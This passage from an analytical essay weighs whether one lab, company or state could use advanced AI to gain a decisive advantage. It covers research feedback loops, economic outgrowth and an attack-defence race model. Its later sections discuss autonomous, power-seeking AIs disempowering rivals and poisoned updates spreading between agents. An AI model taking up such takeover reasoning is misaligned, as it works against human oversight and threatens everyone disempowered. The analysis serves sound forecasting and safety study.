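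Whether the leading project can widen its lead depends on where discoveries happen. If all projects keep everything secret, they resemble two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the lag stays fixed at three seconds. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from work that speeds up its rivals equally, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread over many projects has a strong built-in tendency to prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage.

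A commenter on the review raised a qualification to this conclusion, which Kokotajlo accepted. If research speeds up but leaks don't, the leader accumulates secrets faster than it loses them. Suppose a secret takes a year to leak and rivals can't get it any other way. A project that makes 100 secret discoveries a year will have about 100 that nobody else knows, and one that makes 1,000 a year will have about 1,000. In both cases the lead is one year, because the lag equals the time secrets take to leak, however fast research goes. When growth is accelerating, a fixed lag is enough for the ratio between the leader and its rivals to rise. Kokotajlo was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the first.

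Much therefore depends on how much of the important research one institution does. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of it inside a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had close to 30% of the computing power used by the five American developers, but less than a tenth of the world's. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, accepted that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company need not fight a government if it can gain control of one through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

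### What could weaken the loop

The ratio would widen only if research accelerated, and a shortage of computing power might prevent that. AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development work. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold while the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, most of them might be waiting for results. They could design better experiments or run smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

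People can also slow the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. Amdahl's law describes this limit in general. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the AI's part took no time, the speed-up would be only 5.

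AI will probably be better at improving the parts of a training process that are easy to check. Suppose two parts each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this. They also think that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code without improving much at messier work. The leader would then be far ahead in this kind of research but less far ahead in most other things.

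A lack of chips would also change which institution benefits. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, perhaps because many improvements only work at scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit, which is the square of the amount of computing power. Two institutions with equal chips would end up level, whichever had discovered the algorithms first. An institution with twice as many chips as its rival would end up with four times the capability, and the rival could not narrow that gap by stealing algorithms.

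Thorstad objects to the assumed growth. He argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He also compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

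The growth model already includes this difficulty as the exponent *b*, so the question is whether research effort can grow fast enough to overcome it. The example of chips suggests that it sometimes can. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so the return to research was roughly 5. That would have been ample for acceleration if chips had done their own research, though they did not, and the industry also needed enormous factories. The return on drug research was clearly much lower. Thorstad's objections are therefore better reasons to measure the return for AI than to assume it is low. He mainly doubts that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but a lead can widen with much less growth than that. In the table, the leader's capability rises only twelvefold while its ratio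 to the follower goes from 1.33 to 5.

### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. Using Epoch AI's data, they calculate that multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

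Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI increased productivity about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to increase nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

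The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, including 3.5-fold and even tenfold, and a survey of technical workers found a productivity gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to each combination, leaving everything else unchanged. Progress is self-sustaining if the result is above 1.

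| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | Twice as productive | Four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most extreme combination passes the threshold. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first 11 of the 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last 5. The recent gain would then be about 20% a point, above the threshold, although the average would still be 9%. Two members of the team, writing for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration (METR 2026).

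The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which buys more chips and data. Davidson and co-authors developed a general theory of such linked loops, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. In their version, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.56 and economic loops totaling 0.5 would together pass the threshold, though neither would alone. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly. The next section covers what such growth could do for a leader.

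More direct evidence on how much AI speeds up research is hard to interpret. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged into its systems each day rose about eightfold. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. Willison (2026) suspects that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster the results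 come.

AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up its own development. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a harder test. According to The Decoder, the contest's 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimates, very roughly, that each one-percent speed-up took people about 16 hours of work. METR let six AI models try to improve on an entry from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 of computing power, and so far AI agents have made only small contributions. That entry was already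 highly optimised, so there may have been little left to improve.

Outsiders depend on the companies for most of this information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size, and that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If so, the rivals of a secretive leader might not learn that its loop had become self-sustaining until after the ratio had begun to rise.

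### A second jump

A balance that survives one period of acceleration could still fail in a later one, because the strength of the loop can change. For example, all seven institutions might reach the same ceiling, with the followers catching up within four months, and then stay level for twenty years. One of them, not necessarily the earlier leader, might then find a way for AI to learn an unfamiliar job from a handful of examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might come across a similar algorithm, which would turn a narrow advance into a broad one.

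This is one form that Bostrom's second transition could take, and its effect would depend on how quickly capability rose compared with how quickly rivals copied each advance. Suppose the new method raises the finder's capability a hundredfold over thirty days. If rivals take four months to copy each advance, the finder will be a hundred times as capable as they are for three months. But after twenty years of advanced AI, rivals may copy much faster. If they take only four days, the finder's advantage never exceeds 1.9 to 1, and it would reach a hundredfold only if the whole jump happened within four days. Rivals could still need months if they had to recruit a human spy to get the method or build new chips to run it.

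## Whether one actor could outgrow the rest

A lead in AI could also become a lead in economic output. If AI and robots can do most kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce still more output. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output this way. A country that did so would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

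### What it takes to reach 99%

Exponential growth doesn't lead there, because it keeps the ratio between equally fast-growing economies constant. But Forethought expects growth to become faster than exponential once AI can do both mental and physical work, while conceding that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. In its simplest model, an economy of initial size *Y*₀ follows

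*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is the same constant for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. This is the same kind of curve that made a fixed lag more and more valuable in AI research.

If countries did not trade, the largest would eventually outgrow all the others. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so a trading bloc of all the other countries would start with 75% and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined.

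The model also gives the amount of growth needed after that. Since 1/*Y* falls at the same speed for every economy, the gap between the rest of the world's 1/*Y* and the leader's stays constant. If the leader has 60% of world output and the rest have 40%, and world output is set to 1, that gap is 1/0.4 − 1/0.6, or 0.83. The leader has 99 times the output of the rest when its own output is 117.6 and theirs is 1.19. By then its economy has grown 196-fold and theirs has tripled.

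| Leader's initial share | Its growth by the time it has 90% | Its growth by the time it has 99% | Growth of the rest by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,401-fold | 25-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold | 3-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 74-fold | 1.7-fold |

A bare majority therefore gives a leader little advantage unless output grows by a very large factor. If a leader that started with a 60% share reached the limits of technology after growing 16-fold, its share would peak at 90% and the others would then catch up. Forethought thinks output might eventually double within weeks, which would make even a 2,401-fold increase (about eleven doublings) fairly quick.

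One country might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's did, that ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

With seven matched institutions, none would be near half of the total, but any four could form a majority bloc and leave the other three behind. Three of those four could then do the same to the fourth, and two of those three to the third. An institution invited to join the first bloc might refuse for fear of being left behind later. Forethought considers this fear but doubts it would always prevent a bloc. A common ideology might hold the bloc together, its members might use AI to make binding promises, and a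 single country's government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

### Trade and copying

A leader that stopped trading would badly hurt itself, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, already knows. Forethought imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. With output doubling every few weeks or months, the leader would soon recover. It might not need to stop trading at all, since the threat could win it terms of trade that let it pull ahead.

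The assumption of equal damage matters a lot. Suppose a leader with 60% of total output loses two-thirds of its output, while the others, who have the chip-printing machines, lose only one-third of theirs. The leader is left with 20% of the original total and the others with about 27%, so it no longer has a majority. It could avoid this by becoming self-sufficient gradually, but that would give the others time to notice and prepare.

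Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other actors could copy the leader. Japan and South Korea grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance improved with more computation at the time of use, and the announcement helped others build similar models. Competitors can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

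To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If several American companies compete to advise a German manufacturer, the manufacturer might keep most of the gains. The new robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation of robots. A ban on such sales would cost the American companies revenue, and their customers might switch to Chinese competitors.

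Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Today's United States would struggle to do this, partly because many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power in a coup might manage it by using obedient AI to control the economy. More likely, an American-led bloc would extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

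How much effort copying takes also depends on how good the copiers' AI is. Kokotajlo's point that leaks and spying happen at human speed applies best to rivals without advanced AI. A German company with AI almost as good as the leader's could study a new robot nearly as fast as the leader designed it. But if progress was very rapid and the company's AI was six months old, the design might be obsolete before the company finished copying it.

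A different objection is that trade enriches both sides. Suppose an actor produces 5 of the world's 100 units of output, and trade with the others adds 10 units each year, split equally between the two sides. In the first year the actor doubles its output to 10, while the others go from 95 to 100. After ten years it has 55 units out of 200, or 27.5%. Its share keeps rising towards 50%, ever more slowly, but never passes it. On these terms, a small actor can easily grow faster than the rest of the world, but it can't come to dominate. More generally, if an actor grows only through trade, its share of output ends up about equal to its share of the gains, so to pass 99% of output it would have to capture more than 99% of the gains.

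This objection is weaker against a leader that keeps its best systems for itself and sells inferior ones. A trade that makes both sides equally richer may still do more for the leader's ability to grow. The leader might sell films, medicines and access to an older AI, and use the proceeds to buy ore, machine tools and labour. Its customers would consume what they bought, while the leader used its purchases to build robot factories. It could continue until its factories supplied most of what it needed, and would then have little use for its customers' money.

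A leader that sells only its older AI needs that AI to be better than anything customers can get elsewhere. With only four months between the first and last of the seven institutions, a leader that sold only models at least four months old would be competing with six others whose models were at least as good, and it would make little profit. If it sold models that were two months old, it would earn more but would also give its followers better tools for catching up. Suppliers such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, because they could wait a few months and deal with a follower instead. Both problems would be smaller for a leader that was several years ahead.

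### Resources beyond the Earth

Forethought's second argument is about resources that nobody yet controls, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. An actor that captured most of the rest could increase its output enormously, even if it used energy no more efficiently than its rivals.

This would not by itself turn a modest lead into dominance. An actor with 60% of the world's output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised what they stood to lose and hurried to claim their share. It would get more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Forethought leaves open whether they could.

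Taking resources in space could, however, make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it has discovered nearly everything there is to discover, the others can catch up by copying. But if it has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's energy, the others could learn everything it knows and together still have only a ninth as much energy.

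### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead would last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feedbacks within the economy keep widening, so that, barring a large outside shock, the follower could not feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and it need not be permanent.

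His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely their economies use it, both measured as logarithms of a ratio, so that zero means parity. Once the initial head start is over, and if both blocs have plenty of chips, the gaps change according to

*dx/dt* = *βz* − *px*

*dz/dt* = *ρx* − *qz*.

Here *p* is the rate at which the follower closes the quality gap by copying, and *q* is the rate at which it catches up in use. The other two terms favour the leader. *β* measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and *ρ* measures how strongly better AI speeds up adoption. If *p* and *q* are positive, the lead is temporary when *pq* is greater than *βρ* and widens when *pq* is less than *βρ*.

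For example, suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.2 a year, and the leader starts with a ratio of 1.5 in both quality and use. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, each ratio falls to 1.16 after ten years and 1.06 after twenty. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, each ratio rises to 3 after ten years and 20 after twenty. The follower copies at the same rate in both cases, and the leader's AI never directly improves itself.

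When chips are scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware allows, which slows it down. But it can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI, improve that AI and raise its income again. In the simplest case, the lead widens when *βμ* is greater than *p*(*s* − *μ*), where *μ* is the rate at which an income lead adds to the hardware lead and *s* is the rate at which the hardware lead would otherwise shrink. The shortage then protects the leader, because the poorer follower cannot afford enough hardware to catch up. Slow investment in other kinds of capital usually delays the divergence without preventing it.

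Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the blocs returned towards parity. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which would give the leader 99% of their joint output if the blocs had equal populations. Extending the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead disappeared.

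These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the rate *p* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, and a negative *p* means that a lead in quality reinforces itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Five-eighths of the range is negative, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed such an explosion. Of these, 1,942, or nearly four-fifths, ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The simulations therefore support his claim that a lead can become decisive without an explosion, but within his ranges a hundredfold gap was rare without one.

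The cause of the divergence also affects what a follower can do about it. Sytsma let the follower impose strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and reinvestment once the leader's income was five times the follower's. These restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. In the explosion cases, the follower had better odds if it acted earlier.

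The model leaves out trade in goods and services, so it can't show whether trade would spread the gains. It assumes that *p* stays the same however far behind the follower is. If copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap might stop growing at some large but finite size. The model also has only one follower, whereas a leader among seven institutions might have to outgrow six that had pooled their research and hardware.

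### How large one organisation can become

To outgrow the rest of the world, one actor would have to manage an enormous economy, or at least make its parts act together. Human organisations find this hard. According to the standard economic explanation, a company does a task itself only while that is cheaper than paying an outsider. As the company grows, managers know less about what their staff are doing, and departments pursue their own aims. Eventually these problems mean that doing an extra task in-house costs more than paying an outsider to do it.

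Suppose adding a task to an organisation of *n* tasks costs *cn* in coordination, while buying the same task from outside costs *t* in searching, bargaining and enforcement. The organisation grows until *cn* = *t*, at a size of *t*/*c*. With *t* at 10 and *c* at 0.01, it stops at 1,000 tasks. If AI cuts *c* to a hundredth of that, the limit rises to 100,000 tasks, and if *c* fell to zero, there would be no limit.

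AI could lower *c* a great deal. Copies of one AI might all have the same goal, so none would need a bonus to work hard or a supervisor to keep it honest. They could share what they learn directly, at computer speed, instead of writing reports. The organisation could train a specialist for each job, so the copies could be as varied in skill as the staff of any company. This is why Bostrom counted the growth of such groups among the routes to a singleton.

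But AI would also make it cheaper to trade. It could find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries in seconds. If it cut *t* to a hundredth as well, the limit in the example would go back to 1,000. So giant organisations gain only if AI cuts the cost of managing by a larger factor than the cost of trading. This seems plausible where rivals distrust each other, because an AI can tell its own copies secrets that it would never put in a contract.

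A giant organisation made of copies would also have weaknesses that a market of independent organisations would not. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time, all three miss it in one case out of a thousand, but three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it 10% of the time. A trick that fools one copy may also fool every other copy. The organisation could guard against this by training AIs that think differently, but it would then have to settle their disagreements, which brings back some of the coordination work it had avoided.

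Shared goals may not last either. Copies that keep learning from different work could come to differ in their values as well as their knowledge. Even if they didn't, they might serve rivals, such as two ministers or the heads of two divisions, and each copy would promote its own boss's interests. The problem is worse for a country than for a company. American AI companies compete with each other, and Forethought expects this to spread their technology abroad whether or not the US government wants to keep it at home.

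### Companies and states

Governments can also limit a company's growth by blocking its mergers, breaking it up, taxing its profits or taking it over. But they may instead help it grow. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this privilege to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". They then become partners of the state for reasons of national security.

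Carvalho wants competition policy to focus less on consumer welfare and more on preventing the accumulation of economic control. A company that sold AI cheaply while buying its suppliers might seem to benefit consumers even as it gained such control. He acknowledges that the danger depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading models. If they can do so cheaply, as open-weight developers have so far, no company would have the market power to absorb the rest of the economy.

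A company's physical capital would also have to grow extraordinarily fast. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world's productive capital, such as machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubles every year, which is closer to what Forethought first expected soon after human-level AI, it has only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. At that rate, it would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else's capital grew in the meantime.

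Forethought originally judged this outcome plausible but unlikely, then raised its estimate because the company might already have AI far beyond human level by the time it started to build. A company has one advantage over a country in that it can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals. But its factories would be on land that some government controlled, and that government would have strong reasons to intervene before the company became the stronger of the two.

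The argument therefore applies well to a large state, and best to a bloc of allies that starts with more than half of world output. A state can control exports and has no competition authority above it. A bloc is large enough but must keep its members from selling to outsiders or leaving. A company could outgrow the rest in this way only if its government protected it or failed to act in time. If the government took the company over instead, its factories and AI would count towards the state's share.

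## Whether one actor could disable all the others

A leader that produced 99% of world output might still be unable to rule the other 1%. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of North Korea in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they struggle to make the country do anything it strongly opposes. To dominate by force, a leader would have to destroy its rivals' ability to resist or retaliate before they could protect that ability.

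### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein analyse this race in their Lag-Attack-Defense model. It has two AIs, and an attack is anything one of them does that permanently disempowers the other unless the other has already put up a defence. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence. Suppose takeoff lasts *T* for both AIs, and the second starts later by the lag. The first can attack at *T* + attack time. The second is safe from *T* + lag + defence time. Since *T* appears in both sums it cancels, and the attack succeeds if

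attack time < defence time + lag.

A follower can lose even if it can prepare a defence faster than the leader can prepare an attack. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, a follower that starts 15 days after the leader will have its defence ready five days too late.

The attack always succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the lag alone or the defence alone. Someone who can only guess at the three durations can therefore still estimate a minimum for the leader's chances. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, a forecaster expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack.

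| Durations, longest first | Probability | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The leader's chance of success is at least 92%, but this result comes almost entirely from assuming that the lag is much longer than the attack time. In another example, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, and the leader's chance is only 0.3%.

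Among the seven institutions of the imagined liftoff, the last is four months behind the first, and the gaps between neighbours average 20 days. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 5, the leader can disable any rival more than 25 days behind it. With equal gaps, that would include the third institution, which is 40 days behind, and everyone after it, but not the second. The balance in this model depends on how close the nearest rival is to the leader, so the average lag of the field can be misleading.

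### Whether the leader would want to attack

An actor that could probably win might still prefer peace. Let *V* be the value the leader puts on victory, *N* the value of not attacking and *F* the value of a failed attack. If it maximises expected value, it attacks when its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

With victory worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the leader needs a 60% chance of success to justify an attempt. If failure is worth 50, because rivals would do little in return, it needs only 20%. If failure is worth −900, because rivals would destroy its cities, it needs 96%, and even the 92% in the table is too low.

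Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect followers almost always to defend, because an unnecessary defence wastes some resources, while being attacked without one means losing everything. They expect leaders almost always to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. That prediction depends on their assumption that victory is worth far more than peace. If victory were worth 100 and the leader gained enough from trade to make peace worth 90, the leader would need a 90% chance of success to justify attacking, even with failure worth 0.

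The leader may also not know that it is ahead. A follower's attack succeeds only if attack time plus lag is less than defence time, because the lag now delays the attacker. With the earlier figures of 30 days for attack, 20 for defence and 15 for the lag, the leader's attack succeeds and the follower's fails. An institution that puts its chance of being ahead at 50% therefore has the same chance of success, below the 60% it needs in the first example. The possibility that another institution is ahead and about to attack also makes defence more attractive. Developers create this uncertainty when they keep their best models unreleased.

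This result is surprising, because political scientists often expect better information to prevent wars by helping rivals agree on terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rule out such agreements in their model. If rivals can bargain, uncertainty about who is stronger may cause more wars than it prevents.

### Many rivals

More rivals make an attack less attractive. The attacker has to divide its resources among more targets and disable all of them before they can respond. It also faces more potential attackers, so it has more reason to spend its time on defence.

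Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of disabling each rival, independently of what happens to the others. With four rivals, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 49 rivals, it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of disabling all 49, the leader would need about a 98.6% chance against each.

These figures make having many rivals look safer than it is. An attacker that fails to disable all 49 rivals would still disable 44 of them on average. If the five survivors were no better prepared for another attack, it would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of disabling them all. They would surely be better prepared and might join forces, but most of the world's independent actors would already be disabled. Having many rivals helps protect the world from one actor disabling all the others in a single attack, but it gives any particular rival much less protection.

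The assumption of independence matters even more. Rivals may run the same operating systems, rent from the same cloud companies, use chips with the same hidden flaw, or build on the same open-weight model. If an attack disables either all of them or none, its chance of success is 90% however many rivals there are. In the intermediate cases below, each individual rival still has a 90% chance of being disabled.

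| What the rivals' defences have in common | Chance of disabling 4 rivals | 6 rivals | 49 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Every rival depends on one of three systems | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% chance of a flaw in all of them, otherwise 50% each | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Everything | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the 49 rivals share only three separate defences, so they are no safer than three rivals with nothing in common. The third row shows that even quite different defences help little if there is a large chance that they all have the same flaw.

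AI may add new ways for failures to spread. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system when they interact. One poisoned model update could affect everyone who installs it, and instructions that make one agent misbehave could pass from agent to agent. The paper deliberately focuses on threats that few people have yet observed, so it is better evidence that failures could spread in these ways than of how likely they are to do so.

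Shared technology also helps the defenders. If one of the 49 finds the flaw first and publishes a repair, all the others can use it. The attacker may also depend on the same software, and would then have to repair its own copy without letting anyone see what it had changed. But the attacker can choose when to strike, and the defenders need every important user to have installed the repair by then.

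### When institutions direct the AI

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model for autonomous, power-seeking AIs that can improve themselves. In the imagined liftoff, institutions direct the AI, which changes what each duration means.

People have to approve an attack and prepare for it. A leader's AI might plan one in 10 days, but if the government then needs 90 days to debate and test the plan and train its forces, the attack takes 100 days. Defending a network takes much less political courage. A follower that lags by 20 days and needs 30 more to install its defences would be safe after 50. Human control therefore probably slows attack more than defence, although many institutions are also slow to repair their own systems.

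A state also has an army, guarded networks and perhaps nuclear weapons before it acquires advanced AI, whereas the second AI in the model has no defence until after its own takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that their picture of attack and defence comes largely from cybersecurity, and that disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war. Disabling a large state would also be more like a conventional war. A company that consists mainly of data centres and files is closer to the AI in their model, because a rival could conceivably destroy it through its computers.

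Institutions may also want less than the AIs in the model do. The United States didn't use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive strike and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest designing AIs that gain only a limited amount from victory, so they have less reason to attack. Many governments may already see only limited gains in victory.

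### Takeoff, timing and strength

Bostrom gives the example of a leader that finishes its takeoff before its rival enters the fast phase, which implies that the shape of takeoff matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree. In their model, success depends only on attack time, defence time and lag, so a takeoff that starts slowly and ends fast gives the same result as a steady one if those three durations are the same.

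They are right about attacks that work only if a particular defence is missing. Once a victim has repaired the one flaw a hacker needs, it hardly matters whether the hacker is twice or ten times as capable as the victim. Bostrom's view fits contests that depend on relative strength, such as a long war between two industrial powers. Suppose the leader's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the lag stays at four months but the leader goes from 1.33 to 5 times the follower's capability, so its chance of winning rises from 57% to 83%.

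Takeoff can matter indirectly even on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own terms, because they accept that more advanced AIs would take less time to attack and defend. Suppose attack takes 60 days, defence takes 30 and the lag is 20. The attack fails because it takes longer than the lag and defence combined, which is 50 days. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast but the lag is still 20 days, attack takes 6 days and defence 3. The attack then succeeds, because 6 is less than 23. Faster AI helps the attacker here even though it speeds up the defender equally. If the lag also shrank tenfold, the attack would still fail.

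Assuming equal takeoff times is another simplification. If they differ, the leader's effective lead is the lag between the two starts plus the follower's takeoff time, minus the leader's own takeoff time. A leader that starts four months ahead but spends twelve months on takeoff, because it tests its AI carefully, is only one month ahead of a follower that takes nine. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligning an AI with human values might slow takeoff in this way, so the less careful developer could gain the advantage.

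The model also has just one round. They consider this reasonable if the first encounter between two AIs would probably settle the matter. In the model, a finished defence works against every later attack, but real defences become outdated. An institution that is safe from this year's AI may be exposed to next year's, so it has to win the race again with each new generation of AI. A leader could also take over one rival at a time, adding each victim's chips and staff to its own. But repeated rounds let rivals punish an attack, which might deter the leader from attacking in the first place.

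Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that bargaining would favour a multipolar outcome if the leader had reasons to keep its agreements, but they mostly doubt that it would have such reasons.

### The balance of attack and defence

Which side is faster depends partly on how much both invest. In cybersecurity, the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will work. If the defender can find almost all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides may first favour attack and later favour defence.

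Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *f*. The attacker needs to find at least one flaw that the defender misses. For any particular flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *f*(1 − *f*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
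|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

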